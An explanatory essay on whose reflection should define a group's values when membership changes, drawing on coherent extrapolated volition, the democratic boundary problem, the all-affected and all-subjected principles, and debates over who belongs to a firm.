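# Whose reflection defines a group's values when its membership changes

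## What it means to extrapolate a group's values, and why membership matters

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what they would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better. People often do this for one another in small ways. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The host brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it after looking in the refrigerator. Trustees, judges and company boards make larger guesses of this kind when they ask what a charity, a country or a firm would want if it understood its situation properly.

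Guessing what a group would want on reflection is much harder than guessing what a person would want, because a group's members come and go. A student society replaces its whole membership every few years, and a century from now a country will have almost none of its present citizens. Anyone making the guess has to decide whether to consult the present members, the present and future members together, or the organisation itself, with its purposes, rules and record, which outlasts its members. These choices can give different answers even when everyone involved reasons well.

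### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known attempt to turn extrapolation into a procedure is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a plan for what a very powerful AI should do. It starts with an example in which a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him.

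Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred wants in the deeper sense. Fred chooses box A, but his volition is for box B, which contains the diamond. Giving him A can be called a mistake for several reasons. He will be disappointed, and he will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the box with the diamond and only guessed that it was A. If he had known the diamond was in B, he would have asked for B. In this case, all of these reasons favor giving him B.

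The case is easy because the better-informed Fred is almost the same man as the Fred who asked. Yudkowsky then turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what code he would want a safe AI to run. Fred would need years of education before he had an answer, he might come out of those years with any of several answers, and the Fred of today might not recognise the man who gave it. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how shaky an extrapolation has become:

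- Spread is unpredictability. Perhaps Fred would end up wanting one thing and perhaps another, and nobody can tell which.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a person who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is now. It is short if he would agree at once and long if he would find the answer incomprehensible.

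Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate each other's values only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting what someone else would want on reflection and too ready to run each other's lives.

Fred with more knowledge is still supposed to be Fred, however far the extrapolation goes. None of the three measures covers what happens when Fred leaves and someone else takes his place, which happens in groups all the time.

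### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should first do what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, and he described the extrapolation as a series of conditions.

The first is that people "knew more", as in the diamond example. The second is that they "thought faster". Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would, after a week's thought, drop it for a simpler one. The third is that they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

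The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People change their views in each other's company, so Yudkowsky wants the model to include their interactions rather than extrapolate each person in isolation. Leaving someone out may therefore remove their influence on everyone else's reflection as well as their vote at the end of it.

The procedure should also leave options open when the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made, and hold back when extrapolated wishes conflict. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should act on the first and stay out of the second. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled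 one held by 60%. Blocking a narrow outcome should also require less agreement than steering everybody into one.

The last conditions concern the procedure itself. It should take into account only the desires that people would want it to, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if they would want that. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people want next. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution, a different AI, or an orderly shutdown. Yudkowsky demoted the rules about agreement two days after first writing them, because he thought a strong enough consensus should be able to replace the starting rules outright instead of having to compromise with them.

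A starting procedure with that much freedom gives its first participants a great deal of power, including over who takes part afterwards. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let them decide, on reflection, whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. But if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky concedes that nothing in CEV rules this out.

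Recent work on AI mostly treats CEV as a point of departure. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. According to *Position* (2026), CEV's test of correctness is still what humanity would want, so nobody can apply the test without first solving the whole extrapolation problem. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the picture of a hidden common goal that an AI could help people discover. These are serious doubts about whether reflection brings people together. The less it does so, the more the answer depends on who is in the group, whereas if everyone's reflection ended in the same place, it would hardly matter whom one consulted.

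### The extrapolation base

The extrapolation base is the set of people, or other beings, whose wishes go into the procedure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treats it as a free parameter of CEV, meaning that somebody has to choose it and each choice yields a different proposal. Choosing "everybody" leaves open whether the base includes embryos and fetuses, people with severe dementia, people in a permanent vegetative state, and the brain-dead, and whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient gets its own weight. Bostrom also asks about past and future generations, animals and anything else that can feel, minds that run on computers, and extraterrestrials.

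One option Bostrom describes is to start with the adults alive when someone creates the AI and let an extrapolation from that base decide whether and how to enlarge it. He adds that the marginal cases are few compared with the base, so the result may not depend much on exactly who is included. That is plausible for fetuses and coma patients, but much less so for future generations, who could far outnumber the base. Yudkowsky compared the six billion people then alive with trillions of possible future lives, or far more. Any club or nation that lasts long enough will also have more future members than current ones.

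In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that the AI could not work out the right base for itself. Moret calls the question of whom to include "standing", and separates it from the questions of how to identify each participant's views and how to combine them. Designers have to answer all three, and a decision to use living humans is already an answer to the first. Yudkowsky's own remark that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" supports Moret's argument, since a procedure that asks people what they want needs some people to ask.

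### Lists, descriptions and groups that change

Even when everyone accepts the wording of a base, it can be read as a list of names, such as Ana, Ben and Chloe, or as a description, such as "the citizens". If Ben emigrates and Dev naturalises, the list still includes Ben, while the description now picks out Dev.

Logicians who study what groups know and believe have had to distinguish groups defined by a list of members from groups defined by a property. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) observes that a list suits a controlled setting with known participants, but that elsewhere one would rather use a property, such as being a doctor. Bílková and Sedlár (2023), in *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, represent a group by a property that may apply to different individuals in different possible worlds.

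*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives the most useful definition of a group whose membership changes. Its example of teamwork is firefighters who start work at a burning building before anybody knows who else will come. Others arrive and some leave, yet the whole effort is one joint action. In the paper, a run *r* is one complete way that events could unfold, and a run paired with a time *n* is a point (*r*, *n*). The group is a function *S* from points to sets of agents, where *S*(*r*, *n*) is the set of members at time *n* in run *r*. A fixed list is the special case in which *S* returns the same people at every point.

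The device carries over from beliefs to values. Let *S* stand for "the members" and let *n*₀ be the date of the extrapolation. A base of present members is *S*(*r*, *n*₀). A base that adds future members is everyone who appears in *S*(*r*, *n*) at *n*₀ or later. The notation shows that membership also depends on *r*, the course of events, which ordinary speech hides. Different decisions lead to different courses of events, and different people may join in each, so "all future members" does not pick out a definite set until someone specifies which future.

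Defining a group by a description doesn't guarantee that the definition will track changes in its membership. Arbital describes the base of CEV as "currently existing humans", but the procedure applies this description only once, at the start. After that, the description works like a fixed list until the procedure's own result changes it. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* also defines groups by description and then treats their membership as settled.

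We must also choose when to consult each person. In Friedenberg and Halpern's rules for changing groups, an agent's beliefs matter only while the agent belongs to the group and is acting as part of it. A parallel rule for values would consult people as they are during their membership. Someone who will join a party in twenty years may be a schoolchild today with no opinion about it, or may not exist yet, and extrapolating from the child differs from extrapolating from the future adult.

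### Judges and beneficiaries

People outside the base can still matter to the group. Here, a judge is someone whose reflection helps define the group's values, and a beneficiary is someone whose welfare may matter under those values. For example, if a town's voters build a playground for children who can't vote, the children are beneficiaries but not judges.

Arbital uses this distinction to answer people who want animals in the base. If humans would care about animals on reflection, then humans' extrapolated wishes will protect animals, and the procedure doesn't need to extrapolate the animals themselves. Bostrom accepts the general point but warns that if the procedure acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Arbital argues, more hopefully, that a few people who care intensely should prevail over a majority that doesn't much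 mind. The two views depend on different details of the rule: how much weight it gives to strength of feeling, and whether it treats protecting outsiders as preventing something or as bringing something about.

Moret thinks being only a beneficiary is too insecure in any case. Suppose the AI extrapolated only the values of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men. The executive might, after ideal reflection, care about everyone equally, but few people would accept the arrangement on that hope, because everyone else's interests would count only as far as the executive turned out to care about them. Moret proposes adding new beings to the base as they come into existence, so that they are beneficiaries at first and judges later. This is roughly what happens when a child reaches voting age or an applicant is admitted to a club.

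The distinction matters for groups with changing membership because present members may sincerely care about their successors and still, even after full reflection, disagree with them about what the group is for.

### A club with a wood

The following case is invented, with numbers chosen so that the possible answers differ. A club of 100 members owns a wood and keeps it open to the public. Of the present members, 60 would on reflection sell the wood and 40 would keep it open. Of the 200 people who will join later, 160 would on reflection lease it out and 40 would keep it open. The club's charter requires it to keep the wood open, and nothing in its record supports doing otherwise.

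| What the extrapolation consults | Sell | Lease | Keep open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 present members | 60 | 0 | 40 | Sell |
| All 300 present and future members | 60 | 160 | 80 | Lease |
| The club's charter and record | – | – | – | Keep open |

None of the 300 people in the example is misinformed or hasty, and all have reflected equally well. The rows differ only in what the extrapolation is based on. Lease wins the second row with the support of 160 of the 300, although no present member favours it. The charter requires keeping the wood open, even though only 40% of present members and 27% of all members support that.

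The second row also depends on how far ahead the club looks, so an instruction to "include the future members" is incomplete unless it specifies a number of years. Suppose ten people join each year and divide in the same proportion, eight for a lease and two for keeping the wood open. Over seven years, that adds 70 future members, and sale still leads with 60, against 56 for a lease and 54 for keeping the wood open. At eight years the lease moves ahead with 64, but it has an outright majority only from the seventeenth year.

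For simplicity, the example counts the people on each side, but Yudkowsky's procedure would not do quite that. A 60 to 40 split is hardly broad agreement, so CEV might not act at all unless one side's wishes were much stronger or clearer than the other's. The wood would then stay open, as the charter requires, but only because CEV had not acted.

Each row of the table corresponds to a general position. On the present-member view, the base is everyone who belongs to the group at the time of the extrapolation, and the 200 who join later are at most beneficiaries. On the future-member view, the base must also include people who will belong to the group later, as judges. On the institution view, the base is the enduring organisation, with its purposes, rules and record, rather than a set of people. This view fits most naturally with the idea of a group agent, a group organised so that it forms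 and pursues goals as a unit. It still requires extrapolation, because reading the charter would not be enough if, for example, the trees became dangerous and someone had to work out what a commitment to public access required.

The club cannot choose among the three views by voting, because it would first have to decide whether 100 or 300 people were entitled to vote. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem.

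## Why a group cannot settle its own membership by a vote

Suppose 50 volunteers look after the club's wood without belonging to the club, and they ask for membership. Of the 100 members, 40 would admit them and 60 would refuse. If only the members vote, the volunteers stay out. If the volunteers vote as well, and all favour admission, they come in by 90 votes to 60. The club could first vote on who may vote on the request, but it would have to decide who may take part in that vote too, and the same 100 or 150 people would presumably divide in the same way. Holding another vote to decide that would raise the same problem, however many votes the club added.

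Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected this problem. Frederick Whelan, who named it the boundary problem in 1983, thought that democratic theory could not solve it. He argued that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist first, and a vote on who may vote starts "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible." The regression need not reach a point where everybody has a vote because, as the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), nothing makes the electorate grow from one step to the next. The club could cycle for ever between the same two candidate electorates.

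This problem arises in real disputes, such as the one over Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. Arrhenius observes that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have thought both borders arbitrary. Both may be sincere democrats, but no referendum can settle their disagreement about who should vote in it.

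The economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed letting every people define itself, even if it excludes some inhabitants because of their race, sex or religion. Dahl replied that the American South was undemocratic towards the black people it excluded. He added that, on Schumpeter's view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, sides with Dahl. Schumpeter's proposal is also circular, because a people must already have members before it can define itself.

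### Who may decide, and who ought to belong

The circle combines two questions. The procedural question is who may decide a group's membership, and the conceptual question is what makes a set of people the right one to make a democratic decision, regardless of who chose them. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) separates the two and argues that the procedural regress rests on a false requirement. Under that requirement, a decision counts as democratic only if a democratic decision adopted its rules, an earlier democratic decision adopted the rules for that one, and so on without end. Since nobody can hold an infinite series of votes, no decision would ever be democratic.

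Their counterexample is a monarch who, just before giving up power, decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal chance to debate and vote. The people then deliberate and reach a unanimous decision. The decision seems democratic even though nobody voted for the decree, and it would still seem so if they would have voted the decree down. Every existing democracy traces back to something similar, so a group may begin from a membership that no vote ever approved. The regress therefore doesn't prove that democracy is impossible, but the example doesn't settle whether the club should begin with 100 people or 150.

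The conceptual question is harder, and Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson doubt that the meaning of the word "democracy" can answer it. They turn instead to the reasons for caring about democracy, so who belongs in the electorate depends on why democracy matters. If it matters because people should influence the decisions that affect them, then everyone affected belongs. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that it matters because people who share a social life should relate to one another as equals. On that view, Earthlings and Martians who never interact lose nothing by making their decisions separately. Someone who values democracy because it regularly replaces the people in power would choose whichever electorate does that best.

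Arrhenius likewise thinks that the answer should come from argument and investigation. He notes that no utilitarian has ever suggested that the principle of maximising well-being should determine what well-being is, and a democrat need not put the correct theory of democracy to a vote. This seems right, but someone still has to apply the theory in doubtful cases, and people who lose by the result can dispute the authority of whoever applied it too.

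### Everyone whom the decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. The case for it is easiest to see in examples. Icelanders have no stake in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they might have one in the hair spray its teachers use, if it destroys the ozone layer. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes had hardly any influence over the site, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, also imagines an American referendum that moves a nuclear test to the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout onto Mexicans alone. If the right electorate is simply the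 people of the territory, the result is not undemocratic.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that the principle would give people votes they should not have. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that a say need not be a vote. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is strong enough to give her a veto, while the suitors' interest entitles them only to send flowers and poems, which she may ignore. This reply answers the objection, but it makes the principle depend almost entirely on which interests are relevant and how much influence each one earns. Arrhenius leaves both questions to a theory that nobody has yet worked out.

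Miller (2020) raises a more general objection in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. Candidates for a job have more at stake than anyone else, yet they don't sit on the selection committee, and employees of firms bidding for a government contract have no part in awarding it. People in this position can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. In the terms introduced earlier, being affected makes someone a beneficiary, but making them a judge requires a further argument. Miller adds that a vote may not even protect newcomers, because a majority can outvote them and may harden its position when they arrive.

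### From "actually affected" to "possibly affected"

In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle, consistently applied, gives a vote to practically everyone. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what is decided. The neighbours lose their view if the club sells its wood to a builder, but are unaffected if it keeps the wood open. Since what the club decides depends on who votes, nobody can list the voters until the vote is over.

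Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. Choosing the question is also a decision, and different voters would choose different questions, so the electorate must include everyone who might be affected by "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot", as Song quotes him. Goodin accepts that this entitles virtually everybody in the world to vote on everything.

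Could the club keep the principle and avoid the expansion? Arrhenius thinks so, because being affected should mean having something at stake in the choice. Take two policies and two groups, X and Y, with numbers for how well each group would do:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Y has ten units at stake and X has five, whichever policy wins, so Y is affected by the choice even if policy 2 wins and leaves Y as it was. Anyone who knows the options can see these stakes before the vote. Where it is uncertain whether people have anything at stake, Arrhenius would scale their influence to the probability that they do, which leaves most people with little or no influence in most decisions.

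This breaks the circle for a fixed pair of options, but it doesn't settle who chooses the options. People who walk in the wood have a stake if the club's ballot is about whether to sell the wood or keep it open, but not if it is about the price of tea at meetings, so whoever drafts the ballot in effect chooses the voters. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, concludes that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one and that on this reading the principle can no longer do its original job of drawing a boundary, because it includes everybody.

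Some theorists would give each person power in proportion to their stake in a decision. Song doubts that this would narrow the electorate much, and it could even give foreigners a greater voice than citizens. American trade policy, for example, may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many Americans, so the Latin Americans would have more say over it. Dahl had earlier reported a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in American elections, and warned readers not to dismiss it as absurd. Goodin discusses the remark in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman (2022).

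### Everyone whom the rules bind

The all-subjected principle looks narrower. Under it, everyone bound by a body of rules should have a say in making them. The best argument for it is that a government can dominate people, because it opens some options to them and closes others, with force behind it. A say in making the rules gives them some protection, though never complete protection. Miller finds this a much better reason for a vote than merely having interests at stake.

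The political theorist Ludvig Beckman distinguishes two readings of the principle. People may be subject to a rule because it legally binds them, or because somebody can force them to obey it. A person who has a legal duty but lives beyond the reach of the police is subject to the rule only on the first reading, and Beckman has suggested requiring both conditions. Arash Abizadeh, another political theorist, relies on coercion. A state threatens foreigners with force if they cross its border without permission, so in his view it owes them, as well as its citizens, a say in how it controls the border. He concludes that the people is in principle unbounded.

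Legal duty can extend just as far. Arrhenius is bound by Sweden's seat-belt law even if he never gets into a car, because he could be prosecuted if he rode in one without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everybody on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it could be prosecuted. Miller replies that a merely hypothetical threat is the wrong kind of subjection, because only subjection that actually shapes a person's life entitles them to a vote.

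That restriction is sensible, but it depends on how much the law affects someone. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) therefore conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle is best treated as part of the all-affected principle. Miller has a different reservation, which matters more for disputed borders. He points out that the all-subjected principle assumes some authority already rules a certain area on certain matters. The principle can determine whom an existing state should enfranchise, but not which state Northern Ireland should belong to.

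### Shared nationality or culture

An older answer is that a people consists of those who share a nationality or a culture. Its defenders argue that this helps hold a democracy together, because voters who identify with one another are more willing to accept defeat, listen to the other side and pay for benefits that go to strangers. Miller thinks that the more one expects of a democracy, the stronger the case for looking to an identity its members already shared. The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that some cultures and religions can survive only with some political separation.

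Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, objects that all this describes the conditions in which democracy works well, but doesn't explain why a person who lacks the shared identity should lack a vote. The affinity answer also works badly when people are fighting about the identity itself, as in Northern Ireland. And it is especially unsuited to finding out a group's values, because a club that counts only lovers of open woods as true members has already decided the question about the wood.

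In his paper in Bowman's volume, Goodin argues that geography, too, was once a good stand-in for affected interests, because neighbours dealt with each other often and in many ways. People now have frequent and serious dealings with others far away, so the same reasoning favours an electorate wider than the local one.

### Boundaries that serve equality and solidarity

Song and Miller instead begin with what a democracy needs to function, then look for boundaries that provide it. Song counts political equality as part of what democracy is, and solidarity as a practical condition for achieving it. Song argues that existing states supply both better than the alternatives because they enforce equal rights, their members have learned to trust one another, and their representatives know in advance whom they answer to.

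The all-affected and all-subjected principles threaten these things even if they don't make the electorate global, because they call for a different set of voters at each decision. Whelan had already noticed this. Song expects that most political conflict would then be about who may vote, and little of it about the matter being decided. Representatives could hardly know whom they represented. People who came together for one vote would also have little reason to give way now in the hope that others would give way later.

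Miller explains why equality needs a lasting membership. In a single vote, the majority usually wins and the minority has no effect. Over a long series of votes, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. A group should therefore consist of people whose interests overlap, and its membership should stay the same long enough for those who lose some votes to win others.

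Arrhenius would answer that the all-affected principle is an ideal for judging institutions, and that an ideal may be impossible to follow fully. This is a fair reply to complaints about cost and confusion. It is less convincing against Miller's point, because even if a people were cheap to assemble, one that dissolves after each vote has no later votes to balance its members' wins and losses. It would also have no lasting values to extrapolate.

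Song also worries about sheer size, but the evidence is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but a 2006 statistical study by Andrew Rose found that larger countries scored better on two measures of democracy and worse on a third, though the third result was not statistically significant. Song distrusts such measures, with some reason, since one of them rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

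The main problem with this approach is that it favours stable membership without determining who the members should be. The club could be equal and friendly with 100 members or with 150. Existing borders are mostly accidental, and a state whose citizens treat one another as equals may still build a nuclear plant next to another country's capital. Song would let the other principles adjust the boundary at the margins, for instance by giving resident foreigners a vote. Miller would go further and redraw it where one cultural group always outvotes another. Miller would also consider changing which matters a body decides or where its decisions apply.

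### Whether any single principle will do

Valentini thinks the search for a general principle is a mistake. Who should decide, what they should take into account, and what the right decision is are three separate questions. If Marc is giving away his own money, he should choose the charity. A teacher should set the exam for a course, even though the students are affected by it and subject to the teacher's authority. A university might let a whole department, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts choose a new colleague, and which works best depends on the department. In each case, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice and the circumstances. Democracy is one such answer, which suits political communities under favourable conditions.

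Valentini's longest example comes from living in Britain as an Italian in 2016. Valentini minded having no vote in the Brexit referendum more than having none in that year's American presidential election, although the American election seemed to have larger stakes. One reason is that it would have been practicable to let long-term European residents vote in the referendum. The second is that they had moved to Britain on certain terms, which the referendum could change without them. Valentini admits that the second reason is open to argument, because every member state had the right to leave the European Union all along.

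One person's sense of grievance is weak evidence, and the workplace examples are stronger. People also try to work out the values of clubs, charities and firms, and the purposes of such groups vary a great deal. Defenders of the general principles can say that they were writing only about political communities, but then the principles don't cover these other groups.

### Who belongs to a firm

Company law usually gives the deciding votes to the shareholders. They receive whatever profit is left after the firm has paid everyone else, which is supposed to give them a reason to want it well run. Stakeholder theory, which dates from the 1970s, also considers everyone else with a stake in the business, but it treats them as beneficiaries. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, objects that the theory mainly concerns what managers owe to stakeholders and has no concept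 of a right to decide.

Stehr gives the example of a steelworks that ventilates its buildings by leaving all the gates open, exposing the surrounding district to the noise. The table shows who would decide whether the gates stay open under each view. Defenders of the shared identity view and of the equality and solidarity view made their arguments about states, and the table extends those arguments to firms.

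| Basis of membership | Who decides about the gates |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The shareholders |
| Being subject to the firm's orders | The staff, and any supplier so dependent that the firm directs it like a department |
| Being affected | Shareholders, staff and neighbours, with customers and rival steelmakers if prices change |
| Shared identity | Whoever identifies with the works, perhaps including retired steelworkers |
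| Equality and solidarity | Most naturally the staff, who face a long series of decisions together |

If the shareholders like open gates because they are cheap, the staff want proper fans, and the neighbours want the gates shut, the choice of principle may well decide the outcome.

Staff count as subject to the firm because an employment contract is incomplete. It lets the employer decide later what the employee will do, whereas a contract of sale fixes the customer's obligation at once. Some suppliers of car parts are in much the same position, since they have invested in equipment that is useful to only one manufacturer and must change their output when that manufacturer tells them to.

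Stehr nevertheless prefers the all-affected principle, because firms have much of their power over people they cannot give orders to. Banks, for example, had no formal authority over the world economy when they caused the financial crisis. Under this principle, a large firm whose emissions affect the climate would have to include all of humanity in its decisions, and Stehr follows the argument as far as replacing the market with democratic planning.

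González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* (2024), count that conclusion against the principle. A firm that had to seat its competitors on its board could hardly compete with them, and many of its effects on others give them no ground for complaint, as when a customer loses a deal to another buyer. They also think that a firm's relation to its staff differs from its relation to outsiders. It limits what its neighbours can do, but it tells its employees what to aim at for half of their waking lives. The law can restrict noise or pollution without abolishing firms, but it cannot do the same with a firm's open-ended authority over its staff, so the staff need a share in that authority.

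Their argument about the boardroom is stronger, as long as the law protects outsiders. Stehr's example of German carmakers who lobbied against stricter emission rules suggests that it may not. Even a worker-owned firm has to decide who its workers are. Cockburn and Preminger, in *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023), use a case study of one such firm to argue that workplace democracy brings new disputes about membership, including what they call "worker migration" across the firm's boundary.

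### What carries over to extrapolation

Much of this debate concerns the limits of real voters, which extrapolation relaxes. Dahl feared that an association of everyone affected would be too large for anything like equal participation. Song fears that its members would lack the information and the motive to take part. Extrapolating people's values does not require them to take part or inform themselves, so size is a weaker reason to keep an extrapolation base small than to keep an electorate small.

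Reflection also removes competence as a test for membership. Arrhenius treats how capable a voter must be as a separate boundary problem, which countries settle roughly by age. People who value democracy because it finds the right answers might choose voters by their ability to find them. But once everyone in the procedure is well informed and has thought carefully, competence excludes nobody, so it can't distinguish members from outsiders.

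Being consulted through extrapolation is not the same as having a vote. Song contrasts liberals, who accept coercion if the person coerced could not reasonably reject it, with democrats like Abizadeh, who require that the person actually have a chance to take part. Extrapolation offers at most the hypothetical justification that liberals accept. Including someone in the extrapolation base therefore does not satisfy any claim she may have to a real vote.

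The principles were also designed to share power over decisions, which is a different task from finding out what a group values. People who walk in the club's wood may deserve a hearing before the club sells it, but that doesn't make their wishes part of the club's values. So the all-affected principle includes too many people for this purpose, whatever its merits for voting. The principles based on common rules or a continuing shared life fit better, but they still require a decision about which dates count, since people not yet born will one day live under the same rules.

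The circularity remains even if the club asks its members to say, after full reflection, whose reflection should count. The 60 who would refuse the volunteers may know everything about them and still want a small club. Yudkowsky's plan to let living humans admit others later doesn't avoid this problem. Stehr makes the opposite suggestion for firms, that everyone affected could vote to narrow the electorate. González-Ricoy and Magaña answer that if an electorate of men and women voted to disenfranchise women, the remaining electorate would not be democratic merely because a democratic vote had produced it.

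Whoever sets up an extrapolation can still follow Arrhenius and choose the base by argument. That argument has to be about whose values make up the group's values. The members' own reflection can't supply it, because the 100 and the 150 might both reflect perfectly and each group still conclude that its own members were the right people to ask.

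## The case for consulting the members alive now

People who want to know what a group values usually ask its members, and only living members can answer. On the present-member view, nobody else's reflection should count as the group's own. Yudkowsky took this position in 2004, when he proposed to start coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) from humanity's billions "as they exist today", and Arbital's article on CEV defends it at greater length. Both versions would let the living admit others later.

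### The living as the source of later values

Yudkowsky started with the living because they "carry the seed complexity", not because he thought they matter more than their far more numerous descendants. As he describes it, human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a designer who reduced them to ten principles would lose the rest. Living minds hold them all. Later generations will get their values from people alive now, directly or through those they raise, so he thought that at least some of the key decisions belong to the living, though future generations could still rethink them.

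He also wanted the extrapolation to run far enough ahead to reveal present practices that later generations will condemn, as most people now condemn slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If a woman's grandchildren will object to something she does, and their objection would persuade her, her extrapolated wishes already take it into account, so nobody has to consult the grandchildren separately.

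This works only for objections that would persuade her. In the club with the wood, the 60 members who would sell still want to after full reflection, even though most later members will prefer a lease. It is also doubtful that being the source of later values gives people the right to decide about them. The living got their values from the dead, so by the same reasoning the dead would have the better claim to decide about those values, contrary to Thomas Jefferson's maxim that the earth belongs to the living.

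The seed argument is more convincing as a point about evidence. Future people have no minds to examine yet, so a model of them would have to start from knowledge of living people and a guess about the conditions in which future people will grow up.

### Letting the first members admit others

Arbital mainly argues that a small base can correct itself. Suppose somebody wants to include all mammals from the start. If nearly everyone would conclude on reflection that mammals belong in the base, extrapolating humanity's wishes will add them. If people would conclude the opposite, designers who had included mammals would have built in a mistake. Either way, it seems safer to begin with living humans and see what they would conclude. The same reasoning, which the article applies to intelligent aliens, would apply equally to future generations. The article says elsewhere that people ought to take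 those generations' predictable wishes into account.

Another risk of starting with a wide base is that outsiders may want terrible things. A person can care about a creature's welfare without wanting to carry out its considered wishes. Arbital describes a scenario in which the extrapolated animals outvote the humans and choose a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Aliens' wishes might be as foreign to people as those of the ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive. All this is speculative, but Moret, who wants animals in the base, admits to having no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would prefer.

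The danger is much smaller with human outsiders. Arbital grants that dead people's wishes would be less alien than those of animals or extraterrestrials, and the same is presumably true of people born in the next century. For most nations, clubs and firms, the case against a wide base must therefore depend on the possibility of including more people later.

That chance matters to Yudkowsky because he distrusts any first design, including his own. He considered an AI that would grant each person's extrapolated wish, but rejected it as a starting point because nobody could then change the rules for how individuals affect one another. A collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one, but he thought the reverse was impossible and called the change a "one-way hatch". He also observed that extra rules are often harder to remove than to add. On this approach, a designer who is unsure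 where a group's boundary lies should pick the option that is easier to change later.

### A line that everyone can see

Arbital also defends consulting the living because they are a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The description "the people who are still alive" is short and covers everyone now taking part in politics.

Agreement matters here because Yudkowsky wanted nobody to have a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are wise enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to consult only Muslims, so the best they can do is tell him to consult the whole world. If that is good advice for him, they should follow it too.

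The political theorist Jon Elster made a comparable point about democracy in a 1994 essay quoted on the economics website Econlib. The rich, the old, the educated, the nobility, men and the followers of various religions have all claimed to be superior to everyone else. Among these rival claims, Elster wrote, "only quantity can emerge as a peaceful focal-point solution." Counting people equally is a good answer to those who want extra weight for themselves, but it doesn't determine whom to count, and the count could in principle include people who will be born next year.

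Consulting only living members leaves out the dead, some of whom have a respectable claim to be included. The mathematician I. J. Good contributed to the field long before most of the people now working in it. Arbital answers that a supermajority of extrapolated wishes could add such people if that seemed fair. It adds that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if the designers don't include him themselves.

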